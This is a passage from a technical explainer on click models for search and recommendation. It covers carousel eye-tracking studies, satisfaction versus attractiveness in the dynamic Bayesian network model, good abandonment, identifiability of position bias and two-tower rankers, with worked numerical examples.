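| 1 | 101 / 2,157 (4.7%) | 47 / 1,363 (3.4%) | 0.076 |
| 2 | 74 / 1,880 (3.9%) | 16 / 1,226 (1.3%) | below 0.001 |
| 3 | 62 / 1,895 (3.3%) | 18 / 1,183 (1.5%) | 0.003 |
| 4 | 47 / 1,952 (2.4%) | 23 / 1,141 (2.0%) | 0.479 |
| 5 | 39 / 1,995 (2.0%) | 24 / 1,097 (2.2%) | 0.661 |

Kang and colleagues argue that the differences in columns 2 and 3 refute the examination hypothesis on this dataset, and they compare the effect to trust bias. We think the evidence is too weak to refute the hypothesis.

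All the participants saw the same 30 screens, so column 2 compares 30 films in row 1 with 30 other films in row 6. The designers gave every genre an equal share of each row, so genre can't explain the gap, but one row may have happened to get more appealing films. The significance test treats 1,880 looks as independent, though many of them are different people looking at the same film. By that test, the gap in column 2 is about 4.3 standard errors. If the looks were equivalent to only a quarter as many independent ones, the gap would be only about 2.1 standard errors, and the p-value of about 0.03 would miss the 0.01 threshold that the researchers adopted because they were making five comparisons. The right discount depends on how much the films differed in appeal, which a film-by-film analysis could estimate.

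A fixation is also only a proxy for examination. RecGaze keeps any fixation of at least 60 milliseconds, whereas Joachims and colleagues described fixations as lasting roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds. Someone moving quickly down the page may fixate briefly on a poster without considering it. If participants considered 80% of the posters they fixated on in row 1 but only 40% of those in row 6, the click rate among fixated posters would be half as high in row 6, even if position had no effect on whether people clicked the posters they considered.

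The task can also affect click rates, because participants chose one film per screen and the films competed with each other. Suppose every film is equally appealing, and 100 people look at only the five visible films in row 1 and pick one. Another 100 look at 30 films across six rows and pick one. A film in row 1 gets about 23 clicks from 200 looks, or 12%, while a film in row 6 gets about three clicks from 100 looks, or 3%. This breaks the examination hypothesis as stated, since a film's chance of being clicked depends on what else the person has seen, but nobody in the example trusts the top row more than the sixth.

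The hypothesis may well be false for carousels, and competition alone would make it false. To show that position itself matters, researchers would need to put the same film in different rows for different people.

### Grids of pictures and products

Before the carousel study, *Investigating Examination Behavior of Image Search Users* (2017) had already reported an eye-tracking study of image search in which the examination hypothesis did not hold. People looked most at the middle of the page, and a picture's content, such as how much it stood out, affected whether they looked at it. *Constructing an Interaction Behavior Model* (2018) adds that people rarely click an image even when they have examined it and it is relevant. They can already see the picture, so they often have little reason to click. An unclicked picture is therefore poor evidence that someone rejected it, just as a search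 without clicks may have succeeded.

These habits differ between kinds of grid. Kang and colleagues review earlier studies in which people viewing grids with the same number of items in every row focused on the top left, much as they do on a page of web results. The bias towards the middle appeared in image search, where picture sizes and row lengths vary. In product search, according to *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (2023), attention falls more slowly than in a list and people often skip whole rows.

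### Click models for other layouts

*Cross-Positional Attention for Debiasing Clicks* (Zhuang, Qin and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that needs no specified scanning order. It estimates how likely people are to examine an item, given the item's position and the items at every other position. The network learns how strongly the positions in each pair affect each other, and nearby positions typically matter more. This lets it work for any layout, including the Chrome Web Store homepage, which stacks several small grids. It still relies on the examination hypothesis, which splits a click into an examination part and a relevance part that does not depend on position, so any failure of that hypothesis also affects the network.

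De Leon-Martinez, Moro and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces*, kept the position-based model and gave every cell of the carousel its own examination probability. Most versions predicted the RecGaze clicks better than the carousel cascade model did, with a typical log-likelihood of −0.2304 against −0.2347 (closer to zero is better). However, the researchers put the cascade model at a disadvantage by estimating each film's attractiveness as its clicks divided by all the times it was on screen, when the model calls for dividing by the times a user would have reached it. The test data also contained only about 240 clicks, of which just two were on films that people had to swipe to.

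Another result from the same experiments is more troubling for click models generally, because the same clicks were compatible with quite different estimates of what people had looked at. The researchers fitted the position-based model with a standard algorithm from four different starting guesses, and all four fits scored −0.2304 on clicks. When scored on both clicks and whether people had looked at each film, the fits ranged from −0.744 to −0.904, not far from the −0.969 of a crude baseline that assumes people look at 2% of the films. The two fits that started from eye-tracking data gave the more realistic estimates. A model that learned its examination probabilities directly from gaze did best on both scores, at about −0.227 and −0.739. Even that depended on the fitting method, since a simpler way of fitting the same model predicted clicks worse than the cascade model did.

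Kang (2026), in *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation*, outlines a model that deals with competition. The user first builds up a set of films by scrolling and swiping, starting from those visible when the page loads, and then chooses one from the set. If film i has utility u_i, its chance of winning is:

P(choose i from the set) = exp(u_i) / the sum of exp(u_j) over all films j in the set

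The overall chance of a click is the average of this over the sets the user might have built. A film's chances fall as the user considers more alternatives, as in the example with 200 people. The work is still in progress. The difficult part is estimating which films people considered, because the log contains only the final click.

The assumptions hold up differently in each layout:

| Assumption | List of web results | Grid | Carousel |
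|---|---|---|---|
| People scan in a fixed order | Mostly, from the top | Depends on the grid; people may skip rows or favour the middle | Mostly downwards, but back and forth between the top two rows and reversed after a swipe |
| People look at nothing beyond the item they click | No; they often look at the next result too | Doubtful where people skip rows | No; they look at the rest of the page and often at lower rows |
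| Once people have looked, position no longer matters | Doubtful, though scanning order could explain the evidence | Reported to fail in image search | Doubtful, with competition between films a likely reason |
| People have rejected what they saw and did not click | A fair guess for results above a click | No, in image search | Only in favour of the chosen film; they may have liked several |

An analyst can apply the position-based model to a new layout by estimating a separate examination probability for each cell, without knowing the order in which people look. The cascade model requires that order in advance, and in a carousel that order changes as soon as someone swipes.

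## Can a click model tell a satisfying result from an attractive one?

Neither basic model has a separate variable for satisfaction. The position-based model covers only behavior up to the click, and the cascade model treats every click as a success. Both can therefore rank a tempting result above a useful one.

Suppose there are two more results for "loose bathroom tap". X is titled "Fix any tap in 30 seconds" but has little useful content. Y has a dull title and a complete repair guide. Half of the people who examine X click it, but it satisfies only one in five of those who click. Only 30% of the people who examine Y click it, but it satisfies four in five of those who do. If 1,000 people examine each result, X gets 500 clicks and satisfies 100 people, while Y gets 300 clicks and satisfies 240. A click model that corrected perfectly for attention would score X at 0.5 and Y at 0.3, and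 an engine that ranked by those scores would put X first.

### A second number for each result

Chapelle and Zhang designed their dynamic Bayesian network model to separate attraction from satisfaction. The name refers to a chain of hidden variables in which the state at each position depends on the one above it. Each result has an attractiveness a and a satisfaction probability s. A third number, γ, measures persistence and is the same for all users and results. The model describes a search as follows:

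1. The user examines the first result.
2. The user clicks it with probability a.
3. If the user clicks, the page satisfies them with probability s. A result cannot satisfy anyone who doesn't click it.
4. A satisfied user stops.
5. An unsatisfied user, whether they clicked or not, goes on to the next result with probability γ and otherwise gives up. The process then repeats from step 2.

Chapelle and Zhang define a result's relevance as the chance that it satisfies someone who examines it:

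relevance = a × s

This is 0.10 for X and 0.24 for Y, the reverse of their order by attractiveness. Someone who examines a result goes on to the next with probability γ × (1 − a × s), so the chance of a click further down is:

P(click at position k) = a_k × γ^(k−1) × (1 − a_1 × s_1) × … × (1 − a_(k−1) × s_(k−1))

If γ and every s are 1, this is the cascade formula. If we added s to the position-based model, clicks would contain no information about it, because examination in that model depends only on position and a satisfying page would not change any later click.

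The order of X and Y now affects clicks and satisfaction differently. With γ = 0.9 and 1,000 searches:

| Order | Clicks on X | Clicks on Y | All clicks | People satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | 500 | 243 | 743 | 294 |
| Y, then X | 342 | 300 | 642 | 308 |

An engine that compared the two orders by counting clicks would choose the first, which gets about 100 more clicks but satisfies 14 fewer people. Some of the extra clicks come from people who found X disappointing and then had to try Y.

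### How much did satisfaction add?

Chapelle and Zhang first tested their new model's estimates of attractiveness by predicting click rates for results in first place, using 58 million sessions from the UK market of a commercial search engine. It had the smallest errors of the models compared, and a γ of 0.9 worked best.

The query "myspace" shows where the older models went wrong. When www.myspace.com was the top result, 97% of users clicked it, but only 11% did when it was second, below uk.myspace.com. A logistic regression on page and position predicted 21% for first place, because a typical page gets about twice as many clicks in first place as in second. The dynamic Bayesian network model predicted 95%, because it accounted for the effect of having an excellent page like uk.myspace.com above. But the cascade model also accounts for the page above, so this success is not specific evidence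 for s.

A second test bears more directly on satisfaction. The researchers ranked pages by a × s and compared the order with paid editors' grades for 392 queries, each with at least ten graded pages. They scored the order with NDCG, a standard measure that equals 1 when the top of the ranking is as good as the grades allow.

| Ranking score | NDCG for the top five |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.705 |
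| Cascade model | 0.730 |
| Dynamic Bayesian network, a only | 0.744 |
| Dynamic Bayesian network, a × s | 0.748 |

Multiplying by s added only 0.004, which was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement over the cascade model came from better estimates of attractiveness.

Part of the problem was that when people went on to the second page of results, the model counted their last click on the first page as a success, although clicking "next" suggests that it was a failure. When Chapelle and Zhang added clicks on "next" and on links above the results, such as advertisements and spelling suggestions, the score rose to 0.765. Ranking by a alone now gave 0.756, and this time the difference was significant, so s had become more useful with a little more information about why people left the list.

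But the editors' grades are an imperfect test of s. Of the pairs of pages that both the model and the editors had ranked, they ordered 20% differently. For "adobe", the editors favoured Adobe's home page, but most users clicked the link to Acrobat Reader, which may well have been what they wanted. For "travel insurance", users preferred well-known insurers to the small specialists that the editors considered more relevant. Those clicks may reflect trust in a brand, and the grades don't measure whether the people who clicked were satisfied.

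The estimates were still useful for training. A ranker trained only on the model's a × s scores did 4% worse against the editors' grades than one trained on grades, and a ranker trained on both did 2% better. Hager and colleagues include the model in their 2025 software library, along with a simplified version that makes it easier to see where s comes from.

### What the last click means

The simplified version sets γ to 1, so unsatisfied users never give up before the end of the page. Anyone who stops clicking must then have found what they wanted on the last page they opened. *Validating Synthetic Usage Data in Living Lab Environments* (2023) gives the resulting estimate, which requires only counting:

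s = sessions in which the item got the last click / sessions in which the item got a click

If an item gets 100 clicks and 60 of them are the last in their session, the estimate of s is 0.6. But if 30 of those 60 people gave up, perhaps because they ran out of time or decided to call a plumber, the page satisfied only 30 of the 100 people who clicked, and the true value is 0.3. The click log is the same whether those 30 people gave up or were satisfied.

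An analyst might hope that this error affects all items equally and leaves their order intact. It need not. Let g be the chance that an unsatisfied clicker makes no further click. The share of last clicks is then:

share of last clicks = s + (1 − s) × g

In the example, 30 of the 70 unsatisfied people gave up, so g is about 0.43. If the same g applies to X and Y, the simplified model estimates s as 0.54 for X, where the true value is 0.2, and as 0.89 for Y, where the true value is 0.8. Multiplying these estimates by attractiveness gives 0.271 for X and 0.266 for Y. Giving up inflates the estimate of s most for the pages that satisfy the fewest people, so X ranks first again even though unsatisfied users give up at the same rate after both pages.

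The full model uses γ to allow for some users giving up, but a γ of 0.9 would barely help here. If everyone who read on clicked something else, the full model would estimate s for the item with 100 clicks as about 0.56. To get 0.3, it would need a γ of about 0.57 after a click. Chapelle and Zhang chose 0.9 because it best predicted click rates in first place, so it may not describe people who have just opened a disappointing page. They acknowledged that persistence should vary between users.

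Arkhipova and Grauer (2014) argued in *Evaluating Mobile Web Search Performance by Taking Good Abandonment into Account* that opening a useless page on a phone is more irritating than skipping it, and gave the two cases separate continuation rates. They had too little data to estimate these rates, so they set them by hand to 0.9 after a skip and 0.8 after a click.

Position can also distort s. A click on the tenth of ten results is always the lowest on the page, so if an item only ever appears there, the simplified model gives it an s of 1, before any smoothing. (Chapelle and Zhang discarded the roughly 3% of sessions in which people clicked out of order.) An endless feed has no last position, but people may stop watching for unrelated reasons, such as their bus arriving. A later section covers this case.

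Relying on the last click can also understate satisfaction. Someone may find a good repair guide and open another to check the advice. The model assumes that satisfied users stop, so it records the first guide as unsatisfying.

### Satisfaction without a click

Step 3 of the model excludes good abandonment, where the results page itself meets the need. Suppose result Z is a plumber's site whose extract includes the phone number. Of 1,000 people who examine it, 600 note the number and leave. Another 50 click, and the site satisfies 40 of them. The model estimates Z's relevance as 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, although Z satisfied 640 of the 1,000 people. If the plumber removed the number from the extract, more people would have to click and the estimate would rise, although searchers would gain nothing.

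Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, estimated how often a Google search could be satisfied without a click. They sampled queries after which the user neither clicked nor searched again for 24 hours, and judged whether an ideal results page could have met the likely need. They decided that it could for "1 USD in GBP" but not for "free ringtones".

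| Country | Abandoned queries that a results page could answer, mobile | The same, PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These are upper bounds, because they include doubtful cases and needs that Google's actual page did not meet. When Li and colleagues checked those pages, they thought Google had clearly or possibly answered 70% of the qualifying queries on mobile and 56% on PCs. They could not ask the searchers, so even these figures depend on guessing what people wanted.

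In *Leaving So Soon?*, Diriye, White and colleagues (2012) asked people why they were abandoning a search at the moment they did so. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five cases had nothing to do with satisfaction or dissatisfaction. A missing click therefore cannot always be counted as a success or a failure.

In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft reviewed search sessions, including video recordings, and decided whether each query had succeeded. They rated 53.2% of the 1,895 abandoned queries as successes and 6.5% of the 5,009 clicked queries as failures. The sample deliberately included extra difficult sessions, so neither figure describes ordinary traffic. Within the sample, though, counting every abandoned query as a failure would be wrong far more often than counting every clicked query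 as a success.

Click models can account for users who are satisfied without clicking. *Constructing Click Models for Mobile Search* (2018) adds a "click necessity" for each result and allows for users who read a result that needs no click and stop because they are satisfied. This model predicted clicks in mobile logs better than earlier models. Better click prediction does not by itself validate the model's estimates of satisfaction, because users who leave satisfied and users who give up can produce the same log.

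Arkhipova and Grauer used reports from users instead. Ten volunteers carried out search tasks on Android phones and reported in a pop-up after each task whether they had solved it. The researchers extended Chapelle and Zhang's model to include the chance that an extract answers the question, which they estimated from the volunteers' reports. They turned the model into a quality score and checked whether the score dropped when they made results pages worse. When they replaced the extracts with mediocre ones for half the queries, the score detected the change in 87.7% of samples of 1,000 pages. A standard score called ERR never detected it, because ERR depends only on the relevance of the pages behind the links.

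### A model that learns from users' reports

For *Incorporating Clicks, Attention and Satisfaction into a Search Engine Result Page Evaluation Model* (2016), Chuklin and de Rijke routed 12 volunteers' searches through their own interface to a commercial search engine and recorded clicks and mouse movements. When volunteers left the results page, a pop-up sometimes asked whether they were satisfied. The volunteers shared 2,334 sessions. Of these, 243 included an answer, and 199 of those were usable. Volunteers said they were satisfied in 74% of the usable sessions.

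Crowd workers separately rated whether each extract answered the question and whether the page it came from did. The two ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.085), so a page's relevance is a poor guide to what people can learn from its extract.

The model has three parts. The attention part estimates whether a user examined an item from its rank, type, size and place on the screen, and counts it as examined if the mouse rested on it. The click part requires both examination and attractiveness, as in the position-based model. The satisfaction part adds up what the user gained from everything on the page:

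P(satisfied) = σ(τ + sum of P(examined) × value of the extract + sum of P(clicked) × value of the page)

Here σ is a function that converts any number into a probability, and τ is a constant. Fitting the model to the volunteers' answers determines how much each rating counts. Unlike Chapelle and Zhang's model, this one lets satisfaction accumulate over several items and doesn't require a satisfied user to stop. Chuklin and de Rijke made this choice because 42% of the crowd workers who said they would click through from an extract wanted to confirm information that the extract already contained.

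The model predicted clicks slightly worse than the position-based and user browsing models but predicted satisfaction much better. The models that had not learned from satisfaction reports predicted satisfaction worse than a baseline that gave every session the same probability of satisfaction. But the baseline had learned the overall rate of satisfaction from the data, and the click-only models' scores had not been adjusted to match that rate, so they could have done worse just because their scores were on the wrong scale.

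Correlation with the volunteers' answers is a fairer comparison, because it doesn't depend on the scale. The new model's correlation was on average at least 0.14 higher than the click-only models'. The model did much worse without the ratings of extracts, as one would expect if people often got their answer from the results page.

The advantage seemed larger on pages with items such as weather boxes or information panels, where the correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.38 for the user browsing model and −0.05 for the position-based model. But these figures come from 20 test searches drawn from 24 such pages, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.38 could easily be due to chance. Most of the volunteers also had a background in computer science. The study is good evidence that satisfaction reports add information that clicks lack, but it is too small to show how much they would add for the general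 public.

### What would give s its meaning

An engine could find out what the last click on an item means by surveying a random sample of the people who leave after it. In the example with 100 clicks, half of the 60 people who left would say that the page had not helped. The analyst could then multiply 0.6 by 0.5 to get the true value of 0.3. With a hundred replies, the standard error would be about 0.05 for the 0.5 and therefore about 0.03 for s. The engine would also have to survey some people who clicked again, to identify those who were already satisfied and wanted a second opinion.

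Few pages get enough visitors for a survey of their own. The analyst could pool the replies for similar queries, devices and positions, estimate the chance g that an unsatisfied clicker makes no further click, and correct each item's estimate:

s = (share of last clicks − g) / (1 − g)

For X, this turns 0.54 back into 0.2. The correction works only if g is about the same for all items in the group. A long page full of advertisements may drive more people away for good than a short, merely unhelpful one, and using a shared g would then overestimate how satisfying the long page is.

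Behaviour other than clicks can make a small number of satisfaction reports more useful. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016) had 60 people carry out tasks on phones and rate their satisfaction. They used signals such as swipes and reading times to separate good from bad abandonment with 75% accuracy. But the individual signals were weak, and total time on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction.

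The Microsoft researchers trained a similar system on their judges' decisions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 0.68 on abandoned queries and 0.75 on all queries. Guessing would give 0.5. By the counts Hwang and colleagues report, calling every click a success and every abandonment a failure would score about 0.78. They reject that rule because it treats all clicked queries alike, and s has to distinguish between those queries.

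Signals can also change meaning when the page changes. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* that a long visit to a result may mean an AI summary above it did not meet the user's need, so an engine would have to collect new reports after a redesign.

It also matters who supplies the answers. When Williams and colleagues had crowd workers judge satisfaction from a query, its neighbouring queries and a screenshot, the first two workers agreed only 73% of the time. Microsoft's judges had much more information, but they also inferred success from behaviour. A model trained on such judgements learns to predict when a search looks successful to an observer. For s to mean that the page satisfied the user, some of the answers have to come from users, soon after they leave the page.

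## When can attention and attractiveness be recovered from click logs?

In the example of the loose tap, results A, B and C stayed in first, second and third place and got click rates of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The position-based model made C the most attractive of the three, and the cascade model made it the least. But even the position-based model allows several readings of the same numbers:

| Assumed drop in attention | Examination of 1st, 2nd and 3rd place | Attractiveness of A, B and C |
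|---|---|---|
| Steep | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 |
| Gentle | 1, 0.75, 0.5 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |

In every row, multiplying examination by attractiveness gives exactly the logged click rates. C is the most attractive result in the top row, all three are equally attractive in the middle row, and A is the most attractive in the bottom row. If everyone examines first place, the log is compatible with any examination probability from 0.15 to 1 for second place and from 0.10 to 1 for third, so the three results could be in any order of attractiveness.

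More searches of the same kind would not help. The standard error of B's click rate is about 0.011 after 1,000 searches and about 0.0004 after a million. The analyst then knows very precisely that attention and attractiveness multiply to 0.15, but still doesn't know either number. This is a failure of identifiability, which means that no amount of such data could determine the model's parameters uniquely. Oosterhuis (2022) points out more generally, in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, that a click model's estimates are sure to approach the truth only if no other values fit the clicks equally well.

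The cascade model gives a unique answer because it has no examination probabilities to estimate, but that answer is accurate only to the extent that people scan the way the model assumes.

### Linking the positions

Suppose the engine sometimes puts B first, at random, and B's click rate there is 0.30, compared with 0.15 in second place. B is equally attractive in both places, so people must examine second place half as often as first. B is also 1.5 times as attractive as A, which has a click rate of 0.20 in first place. C's attractiveness is still undetermined, because no page has yet appeared both in third place and in one of the other two.

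The missing link can come from another page, even one shown for a different query. Suppose a page about train times has a click rate of 0.20 in second place and 0.10 in third. People then examine third place half as often as second. Since they examine second place half as often as first, they examine third a quarter as often as first. C's attractiveness is therefore 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40, even though C has never appeared in another position. This works only if attention falls with position in the same way for both queries.

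*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this reasoning into a general condition. It represents each position as a dot and joins two dots if at least one item has appeared in both positions. If the examination hypothesis holds and the click rates are exact, the log determines every item's attractiveness, up to a common scale, if and only if the dots form one connected network.

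To see why, suppose that a second set of values, θ′ and a′, fits the clicks as well as the true values θ and a. For an item d that has appeared at positions j and k:

θ_j × a_d = θ′_j × a′_d and θ_k × a_d = θ′_k × a′_d

Rearranging gives:

θ′_j / θ_j = a_d / a′_d = θ′_k / θ_k

The second set must therefore scale both examination probabilities by the same factor. The same holds for every linked pair, so in a connected network one factor applies to all positions and all items. If the network has two separate pieces, the analyst can double the attractiveness of every item in one piece and halve the examination probabilities there without changing the predicted clicks. Some items in that piece may then rank above items in the other.

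Clicks don't fix the scale of attractiveness, because multiplying every attractiveness value by a common factor and dividing every examination probability by it predicts the same clicks. The example set the examination probability of first place to 1 by convention. If only 80% of people look at first place, the attractiveness values become 0.25, 0.375 and 0.50 instead of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The order is unchanged, which is enough for ranking but not for estimating what share of the people who read a title wanted the page. From the clicks, we can conclude only that at least 40% of people examine first place, since a smaller share would put C's attractiveness above 1.

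Chen and colleagues simulated clicks on a log whose positions formed two separate groups. Three widely used training methods predicted the clicks almost perfectly, yet the correlations between their estimates and the true attractiveness averaged only 0.58, 0.71 and 0.83. Adding more clicks did not improve the estimates, but moving one item to link the two groups raised the correlations to between 0.98 and 1.00.

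In general, a log whose positions form K separate groups needs only K − 1 such moves, far fewer than shuffling the results of every query. Some moves are more informative than others. With N impressions in each place and click rates p and q, the relative standard error of the estimated drop in attention is roughly:

√((1/p + 1/q − 2) / N)

After 1,000 impressions in each place, the ratio of item B's two click rates, 0.30 and 0.15, has a relative standard error of about 9%. For an item with rates of 0.03 and 0.015, the error is about 31%. An engineer should therefore choose items that people click often and move them between places where people look.

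Ordinary changes in ranking can also provide links, but they are less reliable than random ones. If the engine promoted B during a cold spell because more people had leaking taps, some of B's extra clicks would come from higher demand, and the analyst would overestimate the effect of position.

When swaps are impossible, the analyst can assume that two positions get equal attention. Chen and colleagues call this merging and found that it works best for neighbouring positions. Even then, it can still give wrong estimates. In the example, assuming that people examine third place as often as second would put C's attractiveness at 0.20 instead of 0.40, making C appear less attractive than B.

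Engineers often want to correct for more than position, and each extra factor makes the condition harder to meet. Five positions, three content types and two kinds of device make 30 combinations, all of which need links. Some of these links may never exist. If every video result has a large thumbnail and no text result does, collecting more logs won't show whether people click videos because of the thumbnail or because they prefer videos.

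In TianGong-ST, a large log of real web searches, Chen and colleagues found 20,704 combinations of position and result type, split into 2,900 unconnected groups. The number of groups alone is not a measure of how much harm the split did, since one rare combination can form a group by itself. In a simulation with 5,000 context types on data from Yahoo, merging raised the correlation with true relevance only from 0.750 to 0.771.

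### Two-tower models

A large service cannot estimate every item's attractiveness from that item's own clicks, because many items have hardly any. Airbnb, YouTube and Yandex have instead used two-tower models, which consist of two neural networks, or towers. The relevance tower scores an item from its features, such as how well its text matches the query, and the bias tower scores the circumstances in which it appeared, such as its position. Engineers train the towers together to predict clicks, then rank new lists with the relevance tower alone.

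In the usual version, analysed by Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, the two scores are added:

P(click) = σ(b_k + r_d)

Here b_k is the score for position k, r_d is the relevance score for item d, and σ converts the total from log odds into a probability. In this additive model, a high enough relevance score can bring an item's click rate close to 1 at any position, whereas in the position-based model the click rate can never exceed the chance that people examine the item's position.

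The ambiguity remains, though. The click rates of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 correspond to log odds of −1.39, −1.73 and −2.20. If the position scores are 0, −0.35 and −0.81, the three results are equally relevant, but if all the position scores are 0, A is the most relevant. The analyst can add any number to a position's score and subtract it from the relevance of everything shown there without changing the predicted click rates. If an item appears in two positions, the shifts for those positions must be equal, so the network argument still applies, with a common shift replacing the common scale.

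Features can also link positions. Suppose one repair guide always appears in second place and an almost identical one always appears in third. A relevance tower that gives similar pages similar scores must attribute most of the difference in their clicks to position. Hager and colleagues derive a limit on the remaining ambiguity. If the features of the two pages differ by a distance D, and a relevance score can change by at most L per unit of distance, the shifts for the two positions can differ by at most 2 × L × D. With L = 2 and D = 0.1, that limit is 0.4 in log odds, or a factor of about 1.5 in the odds of a click.

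In a test on a million simulated searches, models that used features recovered the true effect of position even though the ranking never changed. A model with a separate score for each item recovered it only when the engine sometimes shuffled the results.

The more features engineers add, the less likely they are to find similar items in different positions, and a very flexible network may give similar items quite different scores. A simpler model makes it easier to compare positions but may describe relevance badly.

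### When the old ranker knew more

Several experiments found that two-tower models get worse as the logging policy (the system that chose what people saw) gets better. One explanation was that good rankers put relevant items on top, which makes the effect of relevance on clicks hard to separate from the effect of position.

Hager and colleagues show that if the positions are linked and the model can match every true click probability, the logging policy has no effect on the estimates, given enough data. The policy matters when the model is wrong, because training adjusts each position's score until the prediction errors at that position average to zero, with each item weighted by how often the policy showed it there. If all the errors are zero, the weights make no difference. Otherwise, they influence which errors the position score has to compensate for.

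Two guides, G and H, might look identical to the new model. Suppose position has no effect on clicks, and people click G 30% of the time and H 10% of the time wherever they appear. The old ranker used editors' notes that the new model lacks, so it put G first in 90% of searches. First place then has a click rate of 0.28 and second place 0.12. Both guides have appeared in both places, so the positions are linked. But because the new model cannot distinguish the guides, it attributes the whole drop to position. It will then overrate other items that usually appear second. If the old ranker had ordered the guides at random, both places would have had a click rate of 0.20, and the model would have correctly found no effect of position.

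In simulations, Hager and colleagues found the same pattern when the old ranker used 136 features and the new model had only 100 of them, and when they fitted a linear model to nonlinear relevance. The error in the position scores grew as the old ranking became less random. A ranker built to put the worst items first caused equally large errors.

Hager and colleagues also traced part of the earlier alarm to how researchers simulate good rankers. A common method is to sort items by expert grades, which the available features cannot fully predict, so the simulated ranker uses information that a model trained on its clicks cannot get from those features. When they used a ranker trained on features instead, the effect shrank greatly. Real companies can still have the problem, for example if undocumented business rules affected past rankings.

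One remedy is to weight each impression by the inverse of the chance that the policy shows that item in that place. In the example, the searches with H first would count nine times as much as those with G first, which restores the click rates of 0.20. (This differs from dividing clicks by the chance of examination, which the next section covers.) The remedy fails if G always came first, and it cannot make the model able to distinguish G from H. In the simulations, it removed the error the policy added but not the error the model would have made with random rankings.

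These simulations generated clicks from the two-tower formula. They tested the effect of wrong assumptions about relevance, but not about how people scan a page.

### Better at clicks, worse at relevance

A model can fit a click log perfectly without recovering attention or attractiveness. In an extreme case, it could set the chance of examination to 1 whenever the user clicked and to 0 otherwise, and give every item an attractiveness of 1.

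*User Browsing Models* (Srikant, Basu and colleagues, 2010) reports a milder version of this failure in Google's search advertisements. People who click one advertisement are more likely to click another. The user browsing model attributes this to attention, but the reason may be a difference in need. Someone ready to buy a camera may find all the advertisements more appealing than someone who only wants to read about cameras.

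To separate the explanations, the researchers looked at advertisements with a click somewhere below them, and assumed that people had read down the list and seen them. If an advertisement were equally attractive to everyone, a click above it should make no difference. But the ratio of actual clicks to the number Google's system predicted was 2.69 times as high when the person had also clicked something above the advertisement.

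The eye-tracking study of Google users showed that people don't always see everything above a click. But for attention to explain the whole ratio, people without an earlier click would have to have seen at most 37% of these advertisements. Students in that study looked at each result above their click at least 55% of the time. Those were ordinary results, and people may well skip advertisements more often, but differences in interest probably account for much of the effect.

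Srikant and colleagues then compared several models with a baseline that ignored clicks on other advertisements. The third column gives the improvement in log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts clicks.

| Model | Why clicks go together | Improvement over baseline | Attractiveness estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| User browsing | Attention | 1.8% | Not tested live |
| Max-examination | Attention, judged from clicks above and below | 2.8% | Worse than baseline in a live test |
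| Pure relevance | Differences in users' interest | 3.2% | Identical to baseline |
| Joint | Both | 3.3% | Not tested live |

For the live test, the researchers adjusted about two million of Google's relevance scores to approximate the max-examination model's estimates, then used them to rank advertisements for a small share of searches. The baseline earned more revenue and got more clicks, even though it had been worse at predicting clicks from the log. The researchers had expected the opposite and retuned the system several times, but the baseline still did better. Ad rankings also depend on bids, so revenue is an indirect test of relevance, but the higher click rate also suggests that the baseline's relevance estimates were better.

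Their worked example shows how a model can predict clicks more accurately than a baseline but estimate attractiveness less accurately. Two advertisements get click rates of 0.20 and 0.10, and half of all people examine the lower one, so its true attractiveness is 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.20. Suppose the user browsing model has learned from other advertisements that the chance of examining second place is 1 after a click on the top one and 0.25 otherwise. These chances average to the correct 0.5 if a third of people click the top advertisement. Only a fifth do here, so the average is 0.4, and the model estimates the lower advertisement's attractiveness as 0.10 / 0.4 = 0.25. Its click predictions, 25% after a click and 6.25% otherwise, are still right because the error in attention cancels the error in attractiveness. The baseline has the correct attractiveness, but its click predictions are less accurate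 because it predicts 10% in both cases.

Much larger datasets have not removed the mismatch. Hager and colleagues used their CLAX library to fit click models to the full Baidu log of more than a billion searches, in under two hours per model on a single GPU. On a smaller log of 10 million searches, an older library took three to 36 hours to fit its more complex models, while CLAX took less than five minutes. Computing time is therefore no longer a strong reason to prefer the simplest models.

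When the researchers gave the models text features and compared their rankings with expert grades, the models that predicted clicks best did not reliably rank best. Cascade-based models ranked well. A mixture of the position-based model and two simpler models beat each of its components at both predicting clicks and ranking. The expert grades may explain part of the mismatch, because they do not always reflect what users want.

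Observing where people look can resolve some of the ambiguity between attention and attractiveness. In the carousel experiments by de Leon-Martinez and colleagues, the model that used eye-tracking data predicted clicks best and most closely matched where people had looked. The researchers concluded that modelling complex layouts requires behavioural signals beyond clicks.

### Estimating the uncertainty

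Most click models report a single number for each parameter, with no measure of its uncertainty. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis replaced each number in the position-based model with a beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1. They call this an epistemic model because the spread represents a lack of knowledge, not the randomness of users' clicks. Each distribution is described by a mean and a confidence. With a mean of 0.30, a confidence of 10 gives a standard deviation of about 0.14, and a confidence of 1,000 gives about 0.014. A neural network produces each item's distribution from the item's features, so the model can also estimate uncertainty for items that nobody has seen yet.

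The epistemic model was tested on simulated clicks, for which the true values were known. It predicted clicks better than the ordinary version and settled after about 100 passes through the data, while the ordinary version had not settled after 1,200. The suspected reason is that the ordinary version has to start with a definite guess for every parameter. Both versions were similarly accurate at predicting how many clicks other rankers would get, but the epistemic model also indicated how large its errors might be. Most of its curves covered the true number of clicks, though a few clearly missed.

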